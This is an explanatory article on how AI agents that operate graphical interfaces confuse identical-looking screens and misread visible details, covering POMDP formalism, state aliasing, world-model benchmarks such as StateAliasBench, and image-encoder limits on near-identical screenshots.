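# How AI agents that operate graphical interfaces confuse similar screens and fall for misleading elements

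## How an AI agent operates a screen

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software the way a person does, through the windows, menus, buttons and text fields of a graphical user interface (GUI). A user gives an instruction in ordinary language. The agent receives a picture of the screen, issues a click, a keystroke or a scroll, and receives a new picture. It repeats this until it signals that the task is finished or reaches a step limit. Such products now browse the web, manage files and operate desktop programs for their users. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a paper that introduces a test for such agents, lists Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as examples.

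Long before today's AI agents, software testers and office-automation firms wrote scripts that fixed every click in advance and had to be rewritten when a layout changed. The survey *Large Language Model-Powered GUI Agents* contrasts those scripts with agents in which a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text and often images, works out each action from the request and the current screen. According to the survey, agents work through the screen because many closed or ageing applications have no API, a set of commands that would let another program control them far more directly. The drawback is that designers made the screens for people, and relied on them to remember what they had just clicked.

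### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a traveller has two bookings at the Hotel Miramar, each for a double room for two nights at €240. One starts on 12 May and the other on 21 May. The traveller tells an agent to cancel the booking that starts on 21 May. The hotel's website shows the bookings as two cards, one above the other, each with its own "Cancel" button.

The cycle starts when the harness, ordinary software that connects the model to the computer, takes a screenshot. The harness sends the screenshot to the model with the traveller's instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model then reasons, usually by writing text. Here, it writes that both bookings are on the page, that the lower card has the right date, and that the next step is to press the button on that card. It then chooses an action from a short fixed list, which typically includes clicking, typing, pressing a key,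 scrolling, waiting and declaring the task done.

To click a button, an agent has to turn a description, such as "the Cancel button on the lower card", into a position on the screen, such as 1,130 pixels from the left edge and 640 from the top. This step is called grounding. Some models write out the coordinates themselves. Other systems pass the description to a second model that specialises in locating screen elements, or draw a numbered box around every element and let the model answer with a number.

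Grounding has improved quickly. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding described elements in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% for that model, against 76.9% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that scores well can find the element it has described, but the test does not measure whether it described the right one.

Next the harness executes the click. The hotel's website receives only the click's position, with no record of which button the agent meant, so if the position falls on the wrong button, the website performs that button's action. The harness waits a moment, takes another screenshot, and the cycle begins again. At the Miramar, the new screenshot shows a small dialog box with no date, only the question "Cancel this booking?" and two buttons, "Yes" and "Go back".

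### What a screenshot and an accessibility tree contain

Most agents work from screenshots. Some also receive, or receive instead, an accessibility tree: a structured text list of the buttons, fields and labels in a window, with their roles and values. Browsers and operating systems maintain these trees mainly for screen readers, the programs that speak a screen aloud for blind users. For the Miramar page the tree might run like this:

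```
list "Your bookings"
  group "Hotel Miramar, 12 May, 2 nights"
    button "Cancel"
  group "Hotel Miramar, 21 May, 2 nights"
    button "Cancel"
```

A screenshot shows what a person would see, including layout, colour, pictures, and how windows overlap. It does not show where a link leads or anything the user would have to scroll or open a menu to reach. Small text can also become hard to read, because harnesses often shrink the image before the model receives it. Some harnesses compensate with a zoom tool that returns an enlarged piece of the screen.

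The tree has nearly the opposite strengths. It gives text exactly, so blur can't make an agent mistake a 12 for a 21, and it can mark a box as ticked or a button as disabled. It may also list elements below the visible part of the page. But it leaves out colours and pictures, and it can list a button as available while a pop-up covers it. Its quality depends on the developer. An unlabelled icon may appear as a nameless "button", and a map or drawing canvas may appear as a single empty entry.

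Some facts appear in neither, such as the contents of the clipboard, whether the hotel's server has recorded a change, and which booking a dialog refers to when it gives no date. The hidden state consists of facts like these, which affect what happens next but do not appear on the current screen.

### Why the current screen is not enough

Decision theory has a standard model for acting on incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state, an action changes that state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent gets evidence about the state but never sees it directly. "Markov" means that the present state, if fully known, would be enough to predict what comes next.

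In symbols, sₜ is the state at step t. For a GUI agent that means everything about the software that bears on what happens next, including the records on the hotel's server. The agent takes an action aₜ. A transition rule, T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each possible next state. An observation rule, Z(oₜ | sₜ), gives the probability of each observation oₜ when the software is in state sₜ. If g is the user's instruction, the agent's history at step t is

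hₜ = (g, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

and its policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), is the rule that assigns a probability to each action given that history.

The Miramar dialog shows why the policy has to depend on hₜ and not just on oₜ. The same dialog, identical pixel for pixel, can appear in two different states. In the first, "Yes" cancels the 21 May stay, and the agent should press it. In the second, "Yes" cancels the 12 May stay, and the agent should press "Go back". An agent that uses only the screenshot must press "Yes" with the same probability p in both states, so it is right with probability p in the first and 1 − p in the second. If the two states are equally common, its average success rate is (p + 1 − p)/2 = 1/2 for any p, and sharper vision would not raise it.

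A memory of the previous click does raise it. Say that a click aimed at the lower card's button lands there 95 times in 100, and otherwise hits the upper card's button. An agent that remembers aiming at the lower card can be 95% confident about the dialog before it appears. The general rule for keeping such a belief up to date, where b(s) is the probability that the agent assigns to state s, is

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Z(oₜ₊₁ | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

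The sum updates the old belief to account for the action. The factor Z then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the new observation, and the sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to one. A dialog without a date is equally likely in both states, so here Z changes nothing and the belief stays at 95%. If the designer had printed the date in the dialog, Z would be zero for one of the two states, and the agent would be certain which state it was in. The agent could also look for better evidence by pressing "Go back", opening the details page of the 21 May stay, and starting the cancellation from there, where there is only one booking to cancel.

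Language models usually approximate this calculation loosely in their written reasoning, using a history they receive as text and images. The approximation can only be as reliable as that history. Screenshots take up a lot of room in the context window, the limited amount of material a model can take in at once, so harnesses commonly discard old ones or replace them with summaries. OpenAI acknowledges, in its account of long Codex sessions, that each round of summarising can leave out details. As an experimental alternative in Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep running notes and search the earlier material. For an agent in front of the Miramar dialog, the detail that matters is a single click one step back, but in a longer job it might be a choice made two hundred steps earlier.

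### Five ways to get the cancellation wrong

Hidden state causes the failure if a stray click has opened the dialog for the 12 May stay and the agent presses "Yes", since nothing on the screen shows the mistake. Misreading causes it if the agent reads a clearly visible "12 May" as "21 May". A look-alike button causes it if the agent reads both dates correctly but clicks "Cancel" on the upper card instead of the identical-looking button on the lower one. A stale screen causes it if an advertisement loads just after the screenshot and pushes both cards down, so that a click aimed at the right card lands on the wrong one. A misleading button causes it if the site follows the dialog with a large green "Continue" that swaps the refund for a voucher, and the agent clicks it instead of the small grey link underneath that completes the cancellation.

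In every case except the voucher, the traveller loses the 12 May stay. Someone who checks only the final list of bookings cannot tell which error was responsible, yet the remedies have little in common. An agent that read the screen more accurately would get the date right, but this would not help with the dialog. A faster agent would run into fewer late advertisements but would be just as easy to steer towards the voucher.

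### How well agents do on short tasks

The usual benchmark for tasks of about this size is OSWorld-Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the underlying OSWorld test as 361 tasks on a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with a program checking the outcome of each. XLANG Lab, the group behind the test, released the Verified edition in July 2025, after a team of about ten spent two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the median task takes a person roughly two minutes, and an agent needs about 30 steps on average.

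Scores on OSWorld-Verified have roughly doubled in a year. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the test makers' verified results, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9% in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% that October and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. These models worked from the screen, without using an accessibility tree or writing code. The highest entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, reached 90.2%, but it could also write programs instead of clicking. No entry above 50% used an accessibility tree. This suggests that current models can get what they need from pixels on tasks like these, but so few entrants used the tree that we can infer little about whether it would help.

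The laboratories' own figures are close to the verified ones. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents gives 83.4% for Opus 4.8, 85.0% for Fable 5 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A one-point gap means little, because it is fewer than four tasks out of 361 and because Fable 5's verified 86.0% comes from a single run, whereas Anthropic's 85.0% is an average over five. Scores also depend on the harness and the step limit. Steel.dev, which keeps a separate leaderboard, cautions that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with a repaired zoom tool and a larger allowance of text per turn, so its score is not directly comparable with older ones. On Yutori's list, Sonnet 4.5 scores 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100, probably in part because a longer run leaves room to undo a bad click.

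An agent that scores 86% still fails about fifty of the 361 short tasks. The newest models' launch tables no longer include this test. Neither Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* nor OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra gives an OSWorld-Verified score, and both companies instead report results on versions of the much longer OSWorld 2.0. On version 2.1, Anthropic lists 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but these averages include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they don't measure the share of tasks completed.

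## When identical screens hide different states

The cancellation dialog for the Hotel Miramar shows no date, so it looks the same whichever booking it is about to cancel. This is called state aliasing, or perceptual aliasing in older literature. Two hidden states produce the same observation, so an agent that relies on that observation alone must treat them the same way.

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), a paper from September, gives an exact definition. Take two histories, hᴬ and hᴮ, each a full record of what the agent has observed and done. Write O(h) for the latest observation in a history, and P(· | h, a) for the probabilities of the various next observations if the agent now takes action a. State aliasing occurs when

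O(hᴬ) = O(hᴮ), and yet P(· | hᴬ, a) ≠ P(· | hᴮ, a) for at least one available action a

Two states are aliased when their screens match but the same click or keystroke leads to different results. A hidden difference counts only if some available action would reveal it. For example, two phones may show the same blank note while their clipboards hold different text. These states are aliased if the agent can paste, but not if it can only scroll or go back.

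The definition covers only the next step. If the Miramar's website displayed only "Booking cancelled" after the agent chose "Yes", both histories would lead to the same next screen. The aliasing would then arise one step later, when the agent opened the list of bookings and found one or the other booking gone.

Identical screens can hide many differences in state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists an application's memory, files, databases and network state. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a paper on generating practice screens for agents, adds scroll positions, stacks of open dialogs and half-finished text edits.

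### Where the idea comes from

The problem is much older than GUI agents. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, built a program that learned to move coloured blocks. To keep its description of the world small, the program registered the features of only two marked objects at a time, in 20 bits. As a result, two different arrangements of blocks could produce the same 20 bits, and one arrangement could produce several descriptions, depending on where the markers pointed. They called this overlap perceptual aliasing, a term they had used a year earlier in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*.

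A toy problem shows how identical-looking states can disrupt learning. Eight places stand in a row with a reward at the right-hand end, so the best policy is always to step right. The third and sixth places look identical, so the learner gives both a single estimated value, which is too high for the third and too low for the sixth. It values the fifth place slightly below the sixth, because the fifth is one step further from the reward. From the fourth place, going back to the third therefore looks better than going on to the fifth, and the learner steps left. Even a learner that starts with the perfect policy drifts away from it, then switches between policies without settling.

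*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) defines the problem as situations that look the same but call for different responses. Its example is a robot that can see only forwards and has to decide whether to back up, which depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. This definition is narrower than one that includes every case where the same action on identical screens has different results. If a user asks an agent to copy an address and paste it into a note, the agent should press "paste" whatever the clipboard holds, but a program can't predict what the note will then say without the address.

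The two papers also proposed different remedies, and today's agents have versions of both. Chrisman's system learned a model that kept track of things out of view. Whitehead and Ballard gave theirs extra actions that moved a marker to another block without touching anything, so the system could look before acting.

### What a predictor loses if it has only the screen

The harm from aliasing is easiest to calculate for a GUI world model, which predicts what the screen will show after a given action. An agent can use one to try out several clicks on predicted screens before acting in the real software. *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another use, replacing real apps in training and testing, because running and resetting large numbers of them takes a lot of resources.

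Early GUI world models described the next screen in words. According to *MobileDreamer* (2026), this takes little computation but loses the positions of elements, while later models that generate the screenshot as an image need far more computation and struggle with fine detail. In *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, Koh, Han and colleagues (2026) present gWorld, which instead writes web code for the next screen and has a browser render it. Code2World does the same.

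gWorld learned from about 260,000 examples, each made up of one screen, one action and the screen that followed. Koh and colleagues write the model as p(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ), with the screenshot in the place of the state. On their tests, the version with eight billion parameters produced an acceptable next screen 74.9% of the time. But the AI judges that marked its predictions received only the current screen, the action and the prediction. A plausible screen that belonged to the wrong history could therefore pass.

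Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* that screen-predicting models also tend to reproduce the current screen and miss the change. Their alternative predicts an action's effect in a compressed internal form, and it raised success rates by up to 40.6% in relative terms over models that predict pixels. This helps a model use its input better, but it cannot supply information missing from the input.

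The minimum loss from a missing fact follows in a few lines. Suppose that the two aliased histories occur with probabilities πᴬ and πᴮ, and write Pᴬ and Pᴮ for the true distributions of the next screen after the action. The predictor receives the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same distribution q. Score it by log loss, −log q(o′), where o′ is the screen that actually appears. Its extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows which history occurred, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖q) = Σ P(o′) log[P(o′)/q(o′)]. On average that comes to

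πᴬ D(Pᴬ‖q) + πᴮ D(Pᴮ‖q)

Let m = πᴬPᴬ + πᴮPᴮ be the mixture of the two distributions. Adding and subtracting log m inside the sums splits the average into two parts:

[πᴬ D(Pᴬ‖m) + πᴮ D(Pᴮ‖m)] + D(m‖q)

Only the last term depends on q. It can't be negative, and it is zero when q = m, so the predictor does best by predicting the mixture. That leaves the part in square brackets, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is above zero whenever both histories can occur and their distributions differ, however good the model is.

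In a simple example, the screen shows a blank note, the action is "paste", and the clipboard is equally likely to hold "12 May" or "21 May". The mixture gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so D(Pᴬ‖m) = log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit, and D(Pᴮ‖m) is the same. The unavoidable loss is therefore one bit, the information needed to tell which date the user copied. If the predictor has to commit to one picture, it will be right half the time. If one date were on the clipboard nine times in ten, the loss would fall to about 0.47 bits and the best guess would be right 90% of the time. Aliasing adds little to the average loss when one of the states is rare, but the best guess is still wrong whenever the user is in that state.

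Extra input can shrink this loss. *The GUI Is Not the State* divides the remaining loss into two terms, one for the information still missing from the input and one for how badly the model uses the information it has. Giving the model the complete history brings the first term to zero but does not guarantee that the model will use that history well.

### StateAliasBench

StateAliasBench measures both using 800 pairs of runs in real Android apps. The two runs in a pair do different things, then arrive at the same screen. The next action is also the same, but its correct result is different in each run. There are 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state.

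In the file pairs, for example, one run confirms moving a file and the other cancels it. Both return to the same empty search box, but typing the file's name finds it in only one of them. In the clipboard pairs, the runs copy different text, open the same blank note and paste. In the playlist or queue pairs, the runs put the songs in different orders, return to a matching screen and open the list. In the timer pairs, the runs might set the same timer at different times and end on the same settings page. After an identical wait, one timer has gone off and the other is still running.

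A stray visual difference, such as the clock in the status bar, could have revealed the answer, so the researchers compared everything they sent to the world models, after all cropping and formatting. The two inputs were identical in all 800 pairs. The researchers also took one pair from each of the test's 25 scripted scenarios and ran both sides three more times. All 150 runs gave the expected result, so random app behaviour does not explain the differences between the two sides.

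The test covered the eight-billion-parameter versions of Code2World and gWorld, without retraining. A pair counts as correct only if the model predicts the right result for both runs. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs, with Code2World before the slash and gWorld after it.

| Input to the world model | Files | Clipboard | Song order | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
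| Complete raw history | 2 / 14 | 51 / 46 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Recovered state, processed by fixed rules | 80 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 71.5 / 68 | 81 / 86.5 |
| True state, processed by fixed rules | 85 / 93 | 100 / 98 | 84 / 84.5 | 95 / 100 |

The zeros in the top row follow from the design. The researchers switched off random sampling, so identical inputs produce identical predictions, and one prediction can't match two different results. Even a perfect model would score zero. With random sampling, a model with no information about the history would get at most a quarter of the pairs right on average by guessing.

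The scores for single runs are a little more informative, though they can't exceed 50%, because a fixed prediction can match only one run of each pair. gWorld reached 42% on files, where the only options are present and absent. Both models scored zero on the clipboard, because they couldn't know which two texts were possible. The one-bit example was easier in this respect, because it gave the predictor both candidates.

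In the raw history row, the models had every earlier screen and action, yet they got only about 13% and 15% of pairs right on average, and most of that came from the clipboard pairs. This is likely because the copied text appears somewhere in the history and the model only has to find it, whereas it has to work out the order of a queue after several moves or the time left on a paused timer.

Histories can still help other world models. gWorld was trained on one screen at a time, so it hadn't learned to read a long record. Fu and colleagues also tested larger general-purpose models, with and without up to three previous steps. When the models simulated recorded phone sessions, history raised GPT-5.5's score for keeping facts consistent from 35.9 to 59.5 out of 100. But the share of recorded actions that its screens could support, counted up to the first failure, rose only from 14.7% to 15.3%.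 When an agent operated a phone simulated by GPT-5.5, history raised progress through the tasks from 51.2% to 70.9%. GPT-5.5 was also the agent and the judge in that test, which may have inflated its result. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less, from 41.4% to 48.1%.

### How much the state summary did

The true states in the last row of the table are the test's own annotations. The recovered states in the row above come from a second, smaller model that reads the history and writes a short record of the hidden state. For a timer, the record shows whether it is active and how many seconds remain. For the clipboard, it contains the copied text.

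The researchers started with Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, and trained four specialists, one for each kind of state. They then trained a single model on the correct records and the specialists' word-by-word probabilities, a technique called distillation. The training set had only 2,538 examples. On StateAliasBench, the combined model wrote the exact record for 88.6% of runs and got both runs right in 84.9% of pairs. So the history contained the answer, and a small model could learn to extract it.

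It did about as well when 4 to 32 further actions separated the crucial event from the prediction, and when the history included confusingly similar events. It did worse on different apps, where its accuracy on single runs was 79.8%, compared with about 85% in the other two tests. Its instructions always specified which kind of state to report, so unlike an agent in real use, it never had to work out that the clipboard, for example, was relevant.

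The recovered record accounts for only part of the jump from 13–15% to about 80%. Fixed rules written by the researchers also worked out what the action would do before the world model received anything. If a timer has r seconds left and the action is to wait for Δ seconds, the timer has gone off when Δ ≥ r; otherwise, r − Δ seconds remain. For a timer with 300 seconds left and a wait of 360, the request to the world model includes the notification's text ("Clock", "Time's up" and "Stop"), so the model only has to draw the notification.

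A further experiment, on files and timers only, added this help in stages. It used the records from the specialists.

| Help given to the world model | Files | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| State record alone | 1 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Plus the result of the action | 4 / 14.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Plus a description of the screen to draw | 26 / 40.5 | 0.5 / 22.5 |
| Full request, rewritten for each model | 78.5 / 85.5 | 84 / 88.5 |

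*Percentage of pairs correct, Code2World / gWorld.*

A correct, compact summary of the state worked no better by itself than the raw history. Results improved when the summary was combined with hand-written rules and a request tailored to each model. The summary was still necessary. In a comparison of two versions of the small model, Code2World got 91.6% of pairs right when both versions had recovered the state, and none of the 73 pairs where both had failed. But this is stronger evidence for tracking state in ordinary software, which then does the reasoning, than for adding a sentence of state to a model's prompt. The approach would also be hard to extend, because somebody has to write the rules for each new kind of state.

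### Does this carry over to agents?

StateAliasBench tests predictors, but an agent may never need the prediction. The researchers therefore used AndroidWorld, a set of 116 ordinary phone tasks, to test whether better predictions help an agent. The agent proposed up to three actions, Code2World drew the expected result of each, and the agent chose one.

With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the success rate rose from 56.03% without a world model to 58.62% with one, and to 60.34% when the world model also received the recovered state. For the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 41.38%, 44.83% and 47.41%. State recovery therefore added 1.72 percentage points (two tasks) for GPT-5.4 and 2.58 points (three tasks) for Qwen3-VL-8B. *The GUI Is Not the State* also reports these as relative gains of 66.4% and 74.8%, but it calculates them against the gain from adding the world model, which was only three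 tasks for GPT-5.4 and four for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Qwen's three extra successes came without any new failures, which is encouraging. But if state recovery made no difference and each changed task were a coin toss, all three would still go the same way a quarter of the time. All three tasks involved files. In the one the researchers describe in detail, the agent had to delete `q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3`, and the unaided world model predicted a screen containing `q2a8_banana.mp3`. The agent kept scrolling until it ran out of steps. With the recovered state, the prediction no longer included the misleading file, and the agent searched for the exact name. The hidden state helped there, but the confusion came from a similar file name rather than from two identical screens.

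A small gain would be expected if few AndroidWorld tasks depend on hidden state, as the researchers themselves note. Fu and colleagues also reviewed 200 failed simulations by GPT-5.5 and the image generator GPT Image 2, which served as world models. They attributed only 25% of the failures to lost context, such as forgotten text or a vanished selection, compared with 42% to a lack of knowledge about how apps behave and 33% to small errors that grew.

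### An agent can remember, or go and look

A more basic objection to judging agents by these results is that a world model has to answer from whatever it receives. An agent was there when the text went onto the clipboard, and if it is unsure what the clipboard holds, it can paste the text into a scratch note and look. Pasting doesn't empty the clipboard, so the check takes only a few steps.

The objection is correct in principle, because the zero for screen-only prediction does not limit an agent with a history. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a paper on agents in long tasks, credits Åström (1965) with showing that the best policy needs either the full history or an equivalent belief about the hidden state. Some systems now maintain such a belief explicitly. *AgentProg* (2025) instructs its agent to keep a written list of facts and hypotheses about the environment, including its hidden variables, and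 to correct it along the way. *Agent-BRACE* trains one model to maintain the belief and another to act on it.

Many agents have a much shorter memory than the objection assumes. The one in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) receives at most the three most recent pairs of screenshot and action from the current task, and *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) likewise gives its agent a fixed number of recent steps. These agents cannot distinguish two histories whose last few steps match, so aliasing occurs again, with the window in place of the single screen. If the agent copied the text ten steps ago, a three-step window no longer shows that it did, unless the agent noted the text down along the way.

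A full history may not be enough either, because the agent has to use it. The raw-history results support this only weakly, since they come from small models trained for another task. *HalluClear* (2026) observes that current agents mostly act directly on their history, without forming an explicit belief about the current state. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) attributes recent progress mainly to better perception and choice of actions, not to explicit tracking of hidden state. The AndroidWorld experiment can't show how much such tracking would help, because the recovered state went only to the world model, not directly to the agent.

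Sometimes the agent's history doesn't contain the fact it needs. The clipboard may hold something from before the agent started, another person may have moved the file, or the hotel's server may have failed to save a change. The agent then has to look. At the Miramar, an agent that is 95% sure which booking the dialog refers to has a 5% chance of cancelling the wrong €240 stay. That is an expected loss of €12 if the hotel gives no refund, so it is worth a few extra clicks to press "Go back" and check. But the agent will do this only if it has some doubt. If it noted "clicked Cancel for 21 May" when the click landed on the other card, it will be confident about the wrong booking and have no reason to check.

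## When the difference is visible but the agent misreads it

A misreading is an error about something that the current screen shows. For example, an agent may read "21 May" on a card that clearly shows "12 May", or carry on as if a closed menu were open. Unlike an error caused by state aliasing, a misreading can in principle be avoided by an agent that receives exactly the same picture.

### Judging an agent by what it could have known

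A cancelled hotel stay looks the same whether the agent misread the date or never had it. *HalluClear* separates the two cases by comparing the agent with the best policy that has only the same information, namely the instruction, the current screenshot and the history. Call that information s̃ₜ. Write Q\*(s̃ₜ, a) for the expected score if the agent takes action a now and the best policy makes every later choice, and a\* for the action with the highest Q\*. The agent's action aₜ is then a hallucination, at tolerance δ, if two conditions hold:

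π(aₜ | s̃ₜ) > π(a\* | s̃ₜ)

Q\*(s̃ₜ, a\*) − Q\*(s̃ₜ, aₜ) > δ

The top line requires that the agent favoured its action over the best one, so a bad action drawn by chance from a sound policy does not count. The bottom line requires that the action was worse than the best one by more than δ, so a harmless detour does not count either.

A policy with access to extra facts, such as the page's underlying code or a replay of what happened next, will score even higher when aliased states call for different actions. Under the definition, that gap does not count against the agent.

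In the earlier example of the undated Miramar dialog, an agent that is 95% sure of the booking risks an average loss of €12 by pressing "Yes". If the extra clicks needed to check cost the equivalent of €1, checking is €11 better on average. An agent that prefers "Yes" has therefore hallucinated if δ is €5 but not if δ is €15, regardless of which stay gets cancelled.

Nobody can calculate the best policy for real software, so *HalluClear* relies on human experts who see only what the agent saw. This makes δ a matter of judgement. The definition also covers more than misreading, since it includes bad plans based on a correctly read screen. *HalluClear* derives eight types of error, four of perception and four of reasoning, from failures on recorded phone tasks.

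| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: screen state | The agent misjudges the condition of the whole screen | It acts while the page is still loading |
| Perception: element existence | It acts on something that isn't there | It clicks a "back" arrow in an empty corner |
| Perception: element attribute | It mistakes an element's look, function or way of working | It taps a slider that it should drag |
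| Perception: element relation | It confuses how elements are arranged, or misses its target | It picks the wrong slot in a grid of hours and dates |
| Reasoning: instruction | It ignores the step it was told to take | It opens the settings instead of clicking the first slide |
| Reasoning: context | It contradicts its history, its permitted actions or its own reasoning | Its action has nothing to do with the plan it has just written |
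| Reasoning: logic | One step of its argument does not follow from another | It decides to go back in order to reach the meeting details |
| Reasoning: fact | It lacks outside knowledge and makes something up | It takes Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, for Paris |

Misreading covers most of the perception half. The exception is when the agent identifies the correct target but its click misses. *HalluClear* classifies this error under element relation, while most other work calls it a grounding error.

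Many failures fit more than one type. In one case, the screen showed that three digits of a PIN were already entered. The agent should have typed the fourth, a 7, but concluded that it still had to enter the third, a 3. The experts labelled this an error of both screen state and context, because the list of earlier actions would also have shown which digit came next.

### How an image encoder loses a small difference

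A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers, which the language model uses in place of the pixels. If two screens produce almost the same numbers, the model will struggle to tell them apart however well it reasons. The effect is like state aliasing, except that the agent received the distinguishing information and lost it during encoding.

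Shrinking the screenshot is the simplest way to lose a visible difference. In 2023, many encoders accepted images 336 pixels wide. Fitting a 1,920-pixel-wide screenshot to that width shrinks everything by a factor of 5.7, so a digit 12 pixels high becomes about two pixels high, and "12" and "21" look the same. If the encoder then cuts the image into 14-pixel squares, each square covers 80 by 80 pixels of the original screen, enough to contain a small icon and part of its label. Newer models accept much larger images, which removes most of this loss.

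Because of its training, an encoder can give two screens similar encodings even when the difference between them is still visible after the image is shrunk. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021 and many later models adopted, learned from pictures paired with captions. Its training pulled each picture's encoding towards that of its own caption and pushed it away from those of other captions. A caption like "a hotel booking page" fits the Miramar's page whichever date is on the card, so this kind of training does little to make the encodings of the two versions differ.

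In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pictures that CLIP confuses in this way. They compared encodings by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. They kept pairs that scored above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. From these they built a test of 150 pairs and 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the models, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat the 25% expected from guessing.

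Bigger encoders with more training data improved on only two of the nine kinds of difference, one of which was an object's state or condition. Higher resolution barely helped, and one encoder's average score fell from 37.8% to 37.0% when its input grew from 224 to 384 pixels a side. But the test images were photographs with large subjects, such as a dog, and resolution matters far more for small print on a screen.

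Those models are now old, and researchers have since tried to improve the encoders themselves. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned several versions of CLIP by inverting a generator that turns CLIP encodings back into pictures, and the retrained encoders did better on the confusing pairs. But the weakness has not disappeared. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) asked models to spot the odd one out, such as a large circle in a grid of small ones, and GPT-4o scored 47.6%.

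### Newer models on near-identical screens

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to a GUI agent's problem. The researchers changed one visual property of one element on each web page and rendered the page again. Thirteen models received both screenshots at their full size of 1,280 by 800 pixels and had to list the differences. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding 40.7% of the 3,900 real changes. On the subtlest third, no model found more than 22.7%.

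Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each found only about 31% of the changes, but they reported a difference in only 0.4% of the pairs that were identical, so the misses did not come from a general tendency to guess. An agent with this profile would rarely report a change that hadn't happened. It would more often press a button, overlook the effect, and perhaps press it again.

The kind of change mattered more than its size. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of altered texts, while the median model found 4.0% of changes in line height. Across the 13 kinds of change, detection barely correlated with the number of altered pixels (r = −0.08) or with the distance between the two CLIP encodings (r = 0.06). Thirteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the models tested may not use the CLIP encoder that measured those distances. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that CLIP-style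 blurring explains most of the misses.

Many of these changes, such as a change in how rounded a button's corners are, would not matter to an agent. Changes in opacity would matter more, because interfaces often fade a button to show that it is disabled. Kimi K2.5, the strongest open model in the test, noticed 58.3% of opacity changes.

Some of the same models score far higher on *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026), which shows them pairs of photographs and drawings and asks them to pick the real difference from four options. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89.6% right and GPT-5.4 got 84.4%, against 30.5% on the web pages. The images are of a different kind, and the answer options make the test easier. Their capitalization and punctuation alone are enough to score 38.2% without looking at the images, and "no difference" is never the right answer.

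The options also indicate what to look for. It seems likely that current models often encode a difference but don't mention it when the question is open-ended. If so, an agent would do better to check a specific point, such as whether the box is ticked, than to look over the screen in general. This won't help every model. xAI's Grok 4.3 chose the right option 90% of the time when the text had changed, but 5.3% of the time when the pairs differed only in added noise.

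### When expectation outweighs the picture

Screen layouts are predictable, and a model trained on millions of them learns what usually appears where. In the table's "back" arrow example, the agent invented the arrow in an empty corner because it expected a button there.

An agent's expectations do the most harm when the visual evidence is weak, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose that clicking a menu opens it 95% of the time, but this time it stayed closed. If the encoded screenshot is ten times more likely when the menu is closed than when it is open, the odds that the menu is open are 0.95 to 0.05 × 10, or 1.9 to 1. An agent that reasons correctly would still be about 66% sure, wrongly, that the menu is open. If the encoding were sharp enough to make the screenshot a thousand times more likely when the menu is closed, the same agent would be 98% sure that it was closed.

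On-off switches give a cleaner test because the right action depends entirely on a visible state. In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) collected phone screenshots containing a switch and paired each with two instructions, one to turn the switch on and one to turn it off. If the switch is already on, an agent told to turn it off should click it, while an agent told to turn it on should only declare the task finished.

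The agents often chose to click even when the switch was already set correctly. OS-Atlas-7B, a small open agent, chose to click in 98.5% of cases when the switch needed changing and in 64.1% when it didn't. UI-TARS-7B, another small agent, did so in 94.3% and 48.3% of cases. The much larger Qwen2-VL-72B clicked in only 20.7% of cases where the switch was already right. In 28.7% of the cases where OS-Atlas should have stopped, its click would have landed on the switch and flipped it, doing the opposite of what the user wanted.

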